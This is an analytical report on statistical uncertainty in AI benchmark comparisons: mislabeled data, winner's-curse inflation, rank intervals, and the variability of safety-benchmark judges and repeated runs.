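RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against the tobacco industry, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. The best published accuracy is 98.8%. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wrote criteria for each type and organised seven student volunteers to review every page, which took about two years. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About 5% of all pages fit none of the 16 types, 3.8% belonged to another type, and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters.

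A model that never matched a wrong label could score at most about 90%. This ceiling rises to 91% if pages that fit several types are not counted as mislabeled, since their given label is one of the acceptable ones. To reach 98.8%, a model must match at least 87% of the remaining wrong labels, even if it classifies every other page correctly.

Models can do this because the training pages contain the same mistakes. Of the "letters" that Larson and Leach reassigned to another document type, 84% were memos, so a model can learn which memos are labelled as letters. The collection also contains placeholder pages reading "image not available online", most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every placeholder page in the test set as an advertisement.

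Models can learn more than labels from the training pages. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, counting copies of the same form with different details filled in. Most pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and a classifier that used only features of these codes was right 69% of the time.

Learning from wrong labels lowered two models' scores on 1,002 pages from other sources and reversed their ranking. LayoutLMv3 has a higher published score on RVL-CDIP than the older LayoutLM, but when both were trained on the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% on the new pages and LayoutLM scored 91.0%. When both were trained on the corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 97.2% and LayoutLM 96.7%. Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages, which it had previously classified as other types.

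SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two general image models not trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 54% to 56% on its original test but 92% to 93% on the new pages. The scores on the new pages were higher than those of any image-only model trained on the benchmark, even with corrected labels. Wrong labels do not explain all of the difference between the two tests, since the new pages also look different and lack the identification codes.

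### When wrong keys can decide a comparison

Since *c* in the formula lies between 0 and 1, wrong keys can shift the gap between two models by at most *e*. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and one model leads by 8 points, that model must also be better on the correctly keyed items, unless its lead is due to chance.

For smaller gaps, the risk depends on how differently the two models treat the flawed items. This table shows how much more often the weaker model must match wrong keys to cancel a true lead of 2 points:

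| Share of wrong keys | Difference in matching rate needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98 points |
| 5% | 38 points |
| 10% | 18 points |
| 16% | 10.5 points |
| 30% | 4.7 points |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' matching rates differed by up to 12 points. A difference that large could cancel a 2-point lead on a benchmark with as many flaws as SWE-bench Verified, but not on one where 5% of the keys are wrong. If one model has learned the key, a much lower error rate is enough to cancel the lead.

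Scattered mistakes in the answer key are less harmful when an item has many possible answers, because models will rarely match them. Systematic mistakes, such as POPE's extra "yes" labels, raise the score of every model that tends to make the same mistake.

The problem is worst when scores are near the ceiling, because the true gaps between models are small and flawed items account for most of the remaining failures. Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong. A model that passes 98% of the sound items and never matches a wrong key fails 11.8% of the benchmark, and 10 of those 11.8 points come from the flawed items. On RVL-CDIP, successive versions of LayoutLM gained only 0.2 to 0.8 points, while more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

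Anyone can calculate each model's *c* directly and rerank the models without the flawed items if the audit's list of those items and the leaderboard's response matrix are both public.

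## How often capability gaps exceed the noise

In September 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows. Grok 4.6 scored 67%, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60%. Someone could use these scores to claim that Astra beats Grok, that it is the best model tested, or that it improved on Sol, but each claim needs different evidence.

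When two models are chosen in advance, the gap between their scores must exceed 1.96 paired standard errors to show that one beats the other. By the rule of thumb for one run per item, Astra's 2-point lead over Grok would need a test of about 2,100 tasks to be significant, while its 9-point gain over Sol would need about 110.

Claiming that a model is the best is stronger than claiming that it improves on an earlier one, because it must beat every rival. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the best for software engineering to date. A top score also tends to be inflated, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones (the winner's curse). A claim of improvement involves only two models, but the developer may have picked the new one from many candidates or tested the old one under different conditions.

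### Why the top score is too high

Suppose ten models have the same true score, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points, which is about right for a 500-item benchmark when accuracy is near 80%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will be too high by an average of 2.8 points (1.54 standard errors). With 100 such models, the average rises to 4.5 points.

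Testing every model on the same items reduces the inflation, because the models then share part of the error. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the inflation among ten models falls from 2.8 to 1.9 points. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves limits on the inflation that don't assume normally distributed errors. For *M* models with independent errors and equal standard errors, the result implies that the inflation cannot exceed $\sqrt{(M-1)/2}$ standard errors, or 2.1 for ten models.

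Xu and colleagues compare two models with true pass rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. In 3,000 simulated tests of 500 tasks, the worse model won 43% of the time. The winner's measured score averaged 51.5% and its true pass rate averaged 50.3%, an inflation of 1.2 points, which is more than twice the true gap between the models. When the true rates were 10 points apart, the expected inflation was less than 0.01 points. This inflation, called the winner's curse, matters most when several models are nearly tied.

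### Estimating the inflation

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the response matrix with a version of the bootstrap:

1. Draw *m* of the *N* tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' results on each task together.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$.

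The last step is necessary because a smaller test has more noise, which inflates the winner's score more. For SWE-bench Verified, *m* is 268 and *N* is 500, so the multiplier is 0.73.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but this works badly when models are tied. One of the tied models will be ahead in the original data by luck, and the bootstrap treats that lead as real. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise large compared with that lead, so the tied models win at more similar rates.

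To test the correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half, and scored them again on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after it. The correction can also subtract too much. In the example with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points although the score had almost no inflation.

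The same draws show how uncertain each model's rank is. A model's 80% rank interval leaves out the extremes at both ends and covers the ranks the model holds in at least 80% of the draws. Xu and colleagues work down from the top, keeping models in one tier as long as the models' intervals all share at least one rank.

### Results from 14 benchmarks

The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier. These are six of the 14:

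| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

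The two largest corrections were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Telecom needed little correction despite having only 114 tasks, because its leader was well ahead of the others.

On SWE-bench Verified, both tied leaders have rank intervals from 1 to 6, and the entries tied for ninth have intervals from 5 to 21. The leading tier contains 13 entries with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals.

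The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. That estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard, so it may not apply to the shorter leaderboards on which the records were set. A direct comparison of old and new leaders is more relevant, and the median rise of 0.8 points, or four tasks, is below the 3.6 points required by the rule of thumb for a paired comparison. Some of the records were surely real improvements, but most of the rises were too small to be good evidence of improvement on their own.

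The method assumes that tasks are independent, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified because its 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption by changing how they drew tasks. The correction for first place, before averaging over the tied leaders, was 1.12 points with ordinary draws, 1.20 when each draw kept roughly the same mix of projects, and 1.16 when each draw kept all the tasks from a project together.

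The size of the leading tier was much less stable. It fell from 13 to 12 with a fixed mix of projects, and to 4 when tasks moved together. Part of the drop to 4 probably comes from test size rather than projects, because that method simulated full-size tests instead of tests with 268 tasks, which narrows the rank intervals. The estimated inflation is therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of the leading tier.

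### Rank intervals from paired tests

Another way to construct a rank interval is to compare a model with each of the others in a paired test. If two of the other 14 models are significantly better and ten are significantly worse, its rank is between 3 and 5. The tests need a stricter significance threshold because, with many comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 66% for ordinary bootstrap intervals. The standard was strict, because an interval had to include every rank that the tied models shared. Still, the result is a reason for caution about bootstrap ranks at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close together. Xu and colleagues' smaller draws reduce the problem, but the resulting intervals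 have no guaranteed coverage.

The result also depends on whether individual answers or subjects are treated as the sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), by the same researchers, compares 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When the researchers treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, every model had a definite rank. The intervals overlapped when they used the 57 subjects as the sample instead, and any of three models could have been fourth.

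An analysis that treats every answer as independent applies only to the questions and prompts used. It also makes tiny gaps statistically significant, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 points.

### Neighbours on judged leaderboards

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) counted how many pairs of neighbouring models a leaderboard can separate when AI judges do the scoring. Ten models answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2. The judges compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model, giving ten verdicts per comparison at temperature 0. Ayyagari then resampled the prompts 20,000 times, using one of the ten verdicts for each, and called two neighbours unresolved if their order held in less than 95% of the samples.

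Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs. The table shows how many were unresolved:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | not completed |

With Gemini, the study's main judge, four to six of every nine neighbouring positions were therefore unresolved. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly repeatable judge would hardly have helped. When Ayyagari averaged the ten verdicts and redrew only the prompts, the number of unresolved positions stayed the same in six of the seven cases and fell by one in the other.

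These counts depend on which ten models are compared, and a group with more varied abilities would have fewer unresolved pairs. However, each model answered every prompt only once, so the counts leave out variation between runs of the same model.

Changing the judge adds error that these counts don't include. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings that people might expect, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in all ten gradings by Gemini, but only eight in every grading by every judge tested.

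### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, as many readers do, is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. If the models answered separate items, a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors is already significant. If they answered the same items and their results correlate at 0.5, a gap of 1.96 standard errors is enough, half of what the overlap test requires.

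*TraceDance* (2026) tests nine models on 107 small benchmarks built from records of agents at work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.5% (interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 29.3% (interval 24.8% to 34.0%). These intervals overlap widely, but the interval for the paired gap of 4.2 points runs from 1.7 to 6.6, and Opus came first in 99.9% of redraws.

The overlap test is still in use. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports the share of neighbouring models whose intervals do not overlap as a measure of its precision. This probably makes the benchmark look less precise than it is.

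Ayyagari warns of the opposite mistake on leaderboards that compare every model with one reference. Two models that beat the reference 80% and 78% of the time are both clearly better than the reference, but this doesn't show that one is better than the other.

### A narrow lead from November 2026

In Anthropic's launch table, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.5% on the 34 tasks of FrontierSWE v2, with five attempts per task. If each model had made only one attempt per task, scored right or wrong, the rule of thumb would give a standard error of 8.0 points for the gap, so a lead would have to be about 16 points to be significant.

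Five attempts and partial credit make the comparison more precise, but calculating the exact standard error requires the results for each task. As a rough guide, averaging many runs on HumanEval cut Wang's paired standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2. If the standard error on FrontierSWE fell by the same proportion, it would be 2 to 4 points, and a gap between models would have to be larger than about 4 to 8 points to exceed the noise.

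The 4.4-point lead passes only at the most favourable end of that range, and Wang's calculation assumes more than the five attempts used here. The lead would be significant only if the gap between the two models' average scores on each task had a standard deviation of no more than about 13 points across tasks. Fable would have to lead by a similar amount on most tasks, with few big wins or losses. The lead is therefore weak evidence that Fable would win on another 34 tasks of the same kind.

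### Improvement on a predecessor

Gaps between generations of models are often much larger. Anthropic's June 2026 system card compares Claude Fable 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 scored 95% and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, averaged over five trials. Even with one trial, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.2 points, so the 6.4-point gap is more than five standard errors. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, although flawed tasks might explain part of it.

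OpenAI reported even larger gains for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 99.9% on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026). Vellum, a software company, notes that another outlet gave Astra's score as 98.6%, perhaps because of a different test setup. That 1.3-point difference could change the ranking of two closely matched models, but it is small compared with a gain of 92 points.

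A large gain can still come from a change in test conditions. On AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%, but Vellum points out that Fable 5 received a zero whenever its safeguards intervened. The gain is real for customers whose tasks used to trigger the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model's ability nearly doubled.

For smaller gains, selection is a more serious problem, because developers try many changes and keep those that raise the score. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) considers a check that runs the old and new versions once each and accepts the new one if it scores higher. This check accepts half of all changes that have no effect.

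Harmful changes can pass too. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a change whose true effect is one standard error below zero. It passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so a loss of one standard error looks like a gain of about half of one. The developer can avoid this bias by measuring the chosen version again on new items.

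### Evidence from several benchmarks

Several benchmarks together can show a difference between models that no single benchmark can establish. If a model leads by one standard error on each of four equally precise, independent benchmarks, its average lead has half the standard error of its lead on any one of them. The average lead is therefore two standard errors, which is enough for significance.

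Two programming results for Claude Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, listed by R&D World (2026), show how this works:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 1.7 |

The last column uses the rule of thumb for one run. Neither gap alone reaches 1.96 standard errors, but the two combined come to (1.6 + 1.7)/√2 = 2.3.

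This calculation removes only independent errors. Both benchmarks contain many flawed tasks, and Mythos 5 would score higher on both if it had memorized more of the expected solutions during training. Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results would also bias the combined figure. The conclusion applies only to programming tasks of this kind; Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on a computer-use test and on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

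Combining more results does not help if a model's lead depends on a few unusual tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined this on ten leaderboards for language, vision, speech, tabular data and time series. Each leaderboard averages results over 8 to 72 datasets or subjects. For every pair among up to 20 top models, Oh checked whether the model with the better average met three conditions:

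- Its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across datasets.
- It won on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the datasets.

Between 39% and 75% of the pairs on each leaderboard failed at least one check. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven hardly changed the failure rate, which Oh attributes to similarities between subjects. Another reason is that the first two checks measure how consistent a lead is, and consistency does not automatically improve with more data.

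A lead can therefore fail these checks without being due to chance. On MMLU, 75% of the pairs differed significantly in an ordinary paired test, yet 39% failed at least one check, so at least 14% did both. These leads were probably real but small or uneven. Someone choosing a model for one subject should look at results for that subject rather than the average.

Oh's significance tests come closer to measuring how often gaps exceed the noise. Across all ten leaderboards, about 43% of the 1,702 pairs differed significantly, without correction for the number of tests. The share was below 10% on the two leaderboards with only eight datasets and one score per dataset.

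### What the surveys cover

None of these studies used a random sample of published comparisons. Xu and colleagues could use only leaderboards that release results for each task, and their data date from August 2024 to April 2026. Ayyagari compared neighbours among ten models, and Oh compared top models. Small gaps are most likely in such comparisons, so the share of unresolved gaps should be lower among all pairs of models.

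The surveys are more relevant to claims of first place, which usually involve close rivals, but even there they may understate the uncertainty. Ayyagari and Xu et al. reused stored answers, so their intervals omit some or all of the variation from running the models again. The intervals also omit differences in scaffold or reasoning effort between companies' own tests. A company's launch table may therefore be less reliable than a leaderboard with the same number of tasks.

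### What outsiders need to check a gap

| Published information | What it lets outsiders do |
|---|---|
| Every model's result on every item | Calculate paired errors, rank intervals and the inflation of the top score |
| Each run separately | Measure run noise |
| Exact prompts, scaffold and settings | Check that the conditions were the same, and repeat the test |
| Version and instructions of the judge, or the grading tests | Grade the same responses again |
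| Number of model versions tried | Judge how much selection could have raised the score |

For leaderboards with an AI judge, Ayyagari recommends grading each response at least five times and using judges from at least two model families. The extra gradings cost little compared with training a model, but they would not have resolved most of the close pairs in that study. Adding prompts would help more than grading the same responses again.

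Current practice falls well short of this. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes the usual leaderboard as ranking models by one average score without testing which leads the data support. Companies often take rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic did this in its June 2026 system card instead of rerunning the other models, so readers cannot compare the models item by item under the same conditions.

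SWE-bench, Tau2-Bench, AlpacaEval, WildBench and LiveBench have released results for individual tasks, so Xu and colleagues could study them without running any models. Such records can still be incomplete. On SWE-bench Pro, only 395 of the 731 public tasks had a released result for every system.

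## How often safety gaps exceed the noise

A typical safety benchmark sends a model harmful requests and reports the unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge classes as harmful. This rate is harder to measure than accuracy in programming or mathematics. People disagree about what is harmful, such as whether a model should explain how surveillance cameras collect private information, so there is no agreed answer key and judges apply different standards. The failures that matter most are rare, so a test may not reveal any. Many models also score close to 0% or 100%, which limits how much their scores can differ.

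### What zero failures prove

Suppose a model fails each request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* requests is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact formula gives these limits:

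| Requests, all without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested six models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, 25 of which concern harassment. The judge that graded the responses found no harmful response to those 25 from any model, with all 12 versions of its instructions. Each model could still respond harmfully to up to 11% of similar requests. Even a model with no harmful responses to 10,000 requests could give 300 harmful responses to a million similar ones.

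Rare failures also make two models hard to compare. If the models are equally safe and only one of them fails an item, it is equally likely to be either one. Five such items would then all be failures by the same model 6.25% of the time, and six would 3.1% of the time. So if one model never fails, the other must fail at least six times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, however long the test is. If the two models' failures are unrelated, distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with 80% power takes about 23,500 requests per model, compared with about 430 to distinguish 5% from 10%.

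### Judges with different thresholds

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, by Emaan Bilal Khan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, separates five benchmarks into their prompts and their scorers (the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold). It tests all 25 combinations on 13 small open models. The five benchmarks take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree.

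The last column of the table shows the average unsafe score that each scorer gave to the same responses, those to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Its own benchmark's prompts | ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer without a refusal | 0.21 | about 0.45 |
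| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.57 | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates policy, rated at least 4 out of 5 | 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | about 0.12 |

The same responses therefore look 12% or 97% unsafe, depending on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave near-maximum scores on the other benchmarks' prompts, so it can hardly tell models apart.

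Overall, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more (median standard deviation 0.155) than changing the prompts (0.099). Khan and Hadfield-Menell reasonably call this comparison suggestive, since the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, the p-value was 0.05, and several of the models are variants of one another.

The choice of prompts also affects how much the scorers disagree. StrongREJECT uses requests chosen for their specific, checkable answers, and the scorers' ratings of responses to them had an average standard deviation of 0.107. HarmEval uses requests that a classifier rated as highly toxic, but such requests can still leave it unclear which responses would be harmful. Its average standard deviation was 0.197.

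Rewording the instructions can change even a single judge's threshold. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded one response per request from each model. The last column shows averages over all 12 versions.

| Model | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 26.2% |
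| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% |

If a regulator allowed an unsafe rate of at most 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three versions of the judge's wording and fail under nine. Most of this variation came from requests about copyright, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their unsafe rate varied by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, so a claim about that category is less sensitive to the judge's wording than a claim about the overall score.

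Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which version is most accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, in tests where people try to make a model misbehave, standard automated judges label considerably more responses unsafe than human reviewers do.

### Which ranks are stable

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether the choice of prompts and scorer changes which models look safer. They ranked the 13 models under every combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. Two models that other developers had altered to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe.

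The middle of the ranking was much less stable. The ranks of WiroAI-Finance, a model adapted for financial text, spanned nine positions, and those of two other models adapted for medicine and finance spanned six each. A range across 20 combinations includes some extreme results, but WiroAI-Finance's rank also had a standard deviation of about 2.6 positions.

Zhang's results for larger models show a similar pattern. DeepSeek V3 had the highest unsafe rate under all 12 versions of the instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and checked whether any two versions put a pair of models in opposite orders. This is a strict test because a pair counts as reversed if even one of the 12 versions orders it differently from the others.

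Of the 15 pairs, the eight whose average unsafe rates in the table differ by more than 10 points each reversed in at most 1% of the redraws. The other seven reversed in 11% to 84%. MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1, the two safest models, reversed in 51.5% of the redraws, so first place was not secure, although Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable.

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Privacy rankings correlated more strongly, at 0.69, with rankings for other harms on the same benchmark, so they depended more on the benchmark than on the harm it was supposed to measure. The same was true for political campaigning and hate speech. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another needs support from more than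 one benchmark.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Many safety tests avoid judges by using multiple-choice questions. Gringras studied this format as part of a larger experiment on six leading models from February 2026. The models took TruthfulQA and three other tests:

- BBQ, which tests for social bias.
- A combined test of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.
- A test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

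Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored responses.

In a separate experiment with 4,400 responses, five of the models answered the same 220 questions with and without answer options. MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI served as non-safety comparisons.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
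| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher when the models answered without multiple-choice options. But software read the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. The differences therefore combine the effects of format and scoring, and do not show that the models behaved more safely in one format.

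Removing the answer options also changed which model came first. With options, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% on the 70 sycophancy questions. Without them, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of each gap is at most about 6 points, so both 15-point leads are significant. Adding more questions would make each result more precise but wouldn't settle which model is less sycophantic.

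One scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. This changed the format without the evaluator asking for it, because the calls that answered the parts usually did not include the answer options. Average safety fell by 7.3 points with this scaffold and by 0.8 with each of the other two. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so the missing options explain only part of the drop.

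The same scaffold moved models in opposite directions on the full set of 500 sycophancy questions. Resistance to sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus, which dropped from first place to third, and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Both changes are far larger than the sampling error on 500 questions. Neither is visible in the average over five models, which rose by only 0.4 points.

A formatting mistake can also look like a safety problem. In a small test of commercial agent software, the software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so models could not choose "unknown". Its absence from their answers suggested a dramatic increase in bias until Gringras read the prompts and found the mistake.

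### One score for safety

Gringras's reliability estimate of 0.251 is for a single score averaged over the four tests. It treats the tests and scaffolds as samples from larger sets, so it describes how well the ranking of models would hold on other tests and scaffolds. The true differences between models have an estimated standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the standard deviation of the error works out to about 4.5 points.

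The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be worthless on other tests or good enough for many purposes. Neither 0.251 nor 0.879 therefore establishes whether combined safety scores are reliable.

The interval is so wide because the estimate uses only five models. Gemini 3 Pro was excluded because it had no usable sycophancy results. The bootstrap resamples the five models with repeats, so a typical sample contains only three or four different ones. The estimated reliability is close to zero when those models happen to be similar, and it can be high when one stands out. Small changes to the analysis also moved the estimate. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy test, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0.00 before Gringras removed some faulty records. The intervals for these three estimates also started at zero.

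Gringras calculates that 12 tests and eight scaffolds would raise the reliability to 0.51, but that projection starts from the same uncertain estimate. A precise estimate would require more models. Until then, a company has no evidence that a combined score is reliable enough to base a release decision on.

Even a reliable combined score can hide the trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

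### Repeating the same request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

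Some of these changes are small, such as from a refusal to a partial answer. When Larsen reduced the labels to safe and unsafe, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if they counted as safe. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels on nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0.

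Larsen then compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the most common label for each request:

| Test | Single runs that match the most common label |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 98.7% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 90.3% |
| All temperatures together | 92.5% |

Across the whole test, three runs raised the match to 95.1% and ten runs to 97.8%. These figures are slightly too high, because the runs being checked also helped determine the most common label.

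The effect on the overall refusal rate is much smaller. Two runs can disagree on a request only if at least one of them differs from the most common label, so at temperature 1.0 they disagree on at most about 19% of requests. If labels change independently across requests, the standard deviation of the refusal rate between runs is at most about 1 percentage point over 876 requests. One run is therefore enough to detect a large difference between two models' refusal rates.

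Even three runs will usually miss a request that a model fails only occasionally. A model that gives harmful help on a request 5% of the time will pass a single run 95% of the time and three runs in a row 86% of the time. Using the most common label also hides the failure, because that label would still be a refusal with more runs. Evaluators should report how often rare failures occur instead of taking a majority vote.

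In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each at temperature 0. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3N E4B had similar safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978, on a conventional test with three runs per prompt. But over 100 runs per prompt, GPT-OSS 20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time.

This contrast overstates the effect of repetition. The three-run score gives half credit to a response that neither clearly refuses nor gives harmful help, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. With half credit, the 100 runs score about 0.924 and 0.876, which is still lower than the three-run scores. Repetition cannot explain the rest of the drop, because it makes an average more precise without changing its expected value. If the runs are independent, run noise in the three-run scores should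 be less than 2 points, so chance is also an unlikely explanation, and something else must have differed between the two tests.

More runs reveal more prompts with occasional failures. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three runs. Estimates for most prompts settled only after about 20 to 50 runs.

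The size of the gap between the two models also depends on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also responses without a clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent responses | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Gemma failed more often under every definition, so the ranking of the two models on these prompts is fairly reliable, but the ratio of their failure rates is not. Broadwater also converts the last row into about 7,800 and 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, but those totals would apply only if users sent the same mix of prompts. Each model gave 9,000 responses to only 90 prompts, so the failure rates on other harmful requests could be quite different.

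### Which comparisons survive

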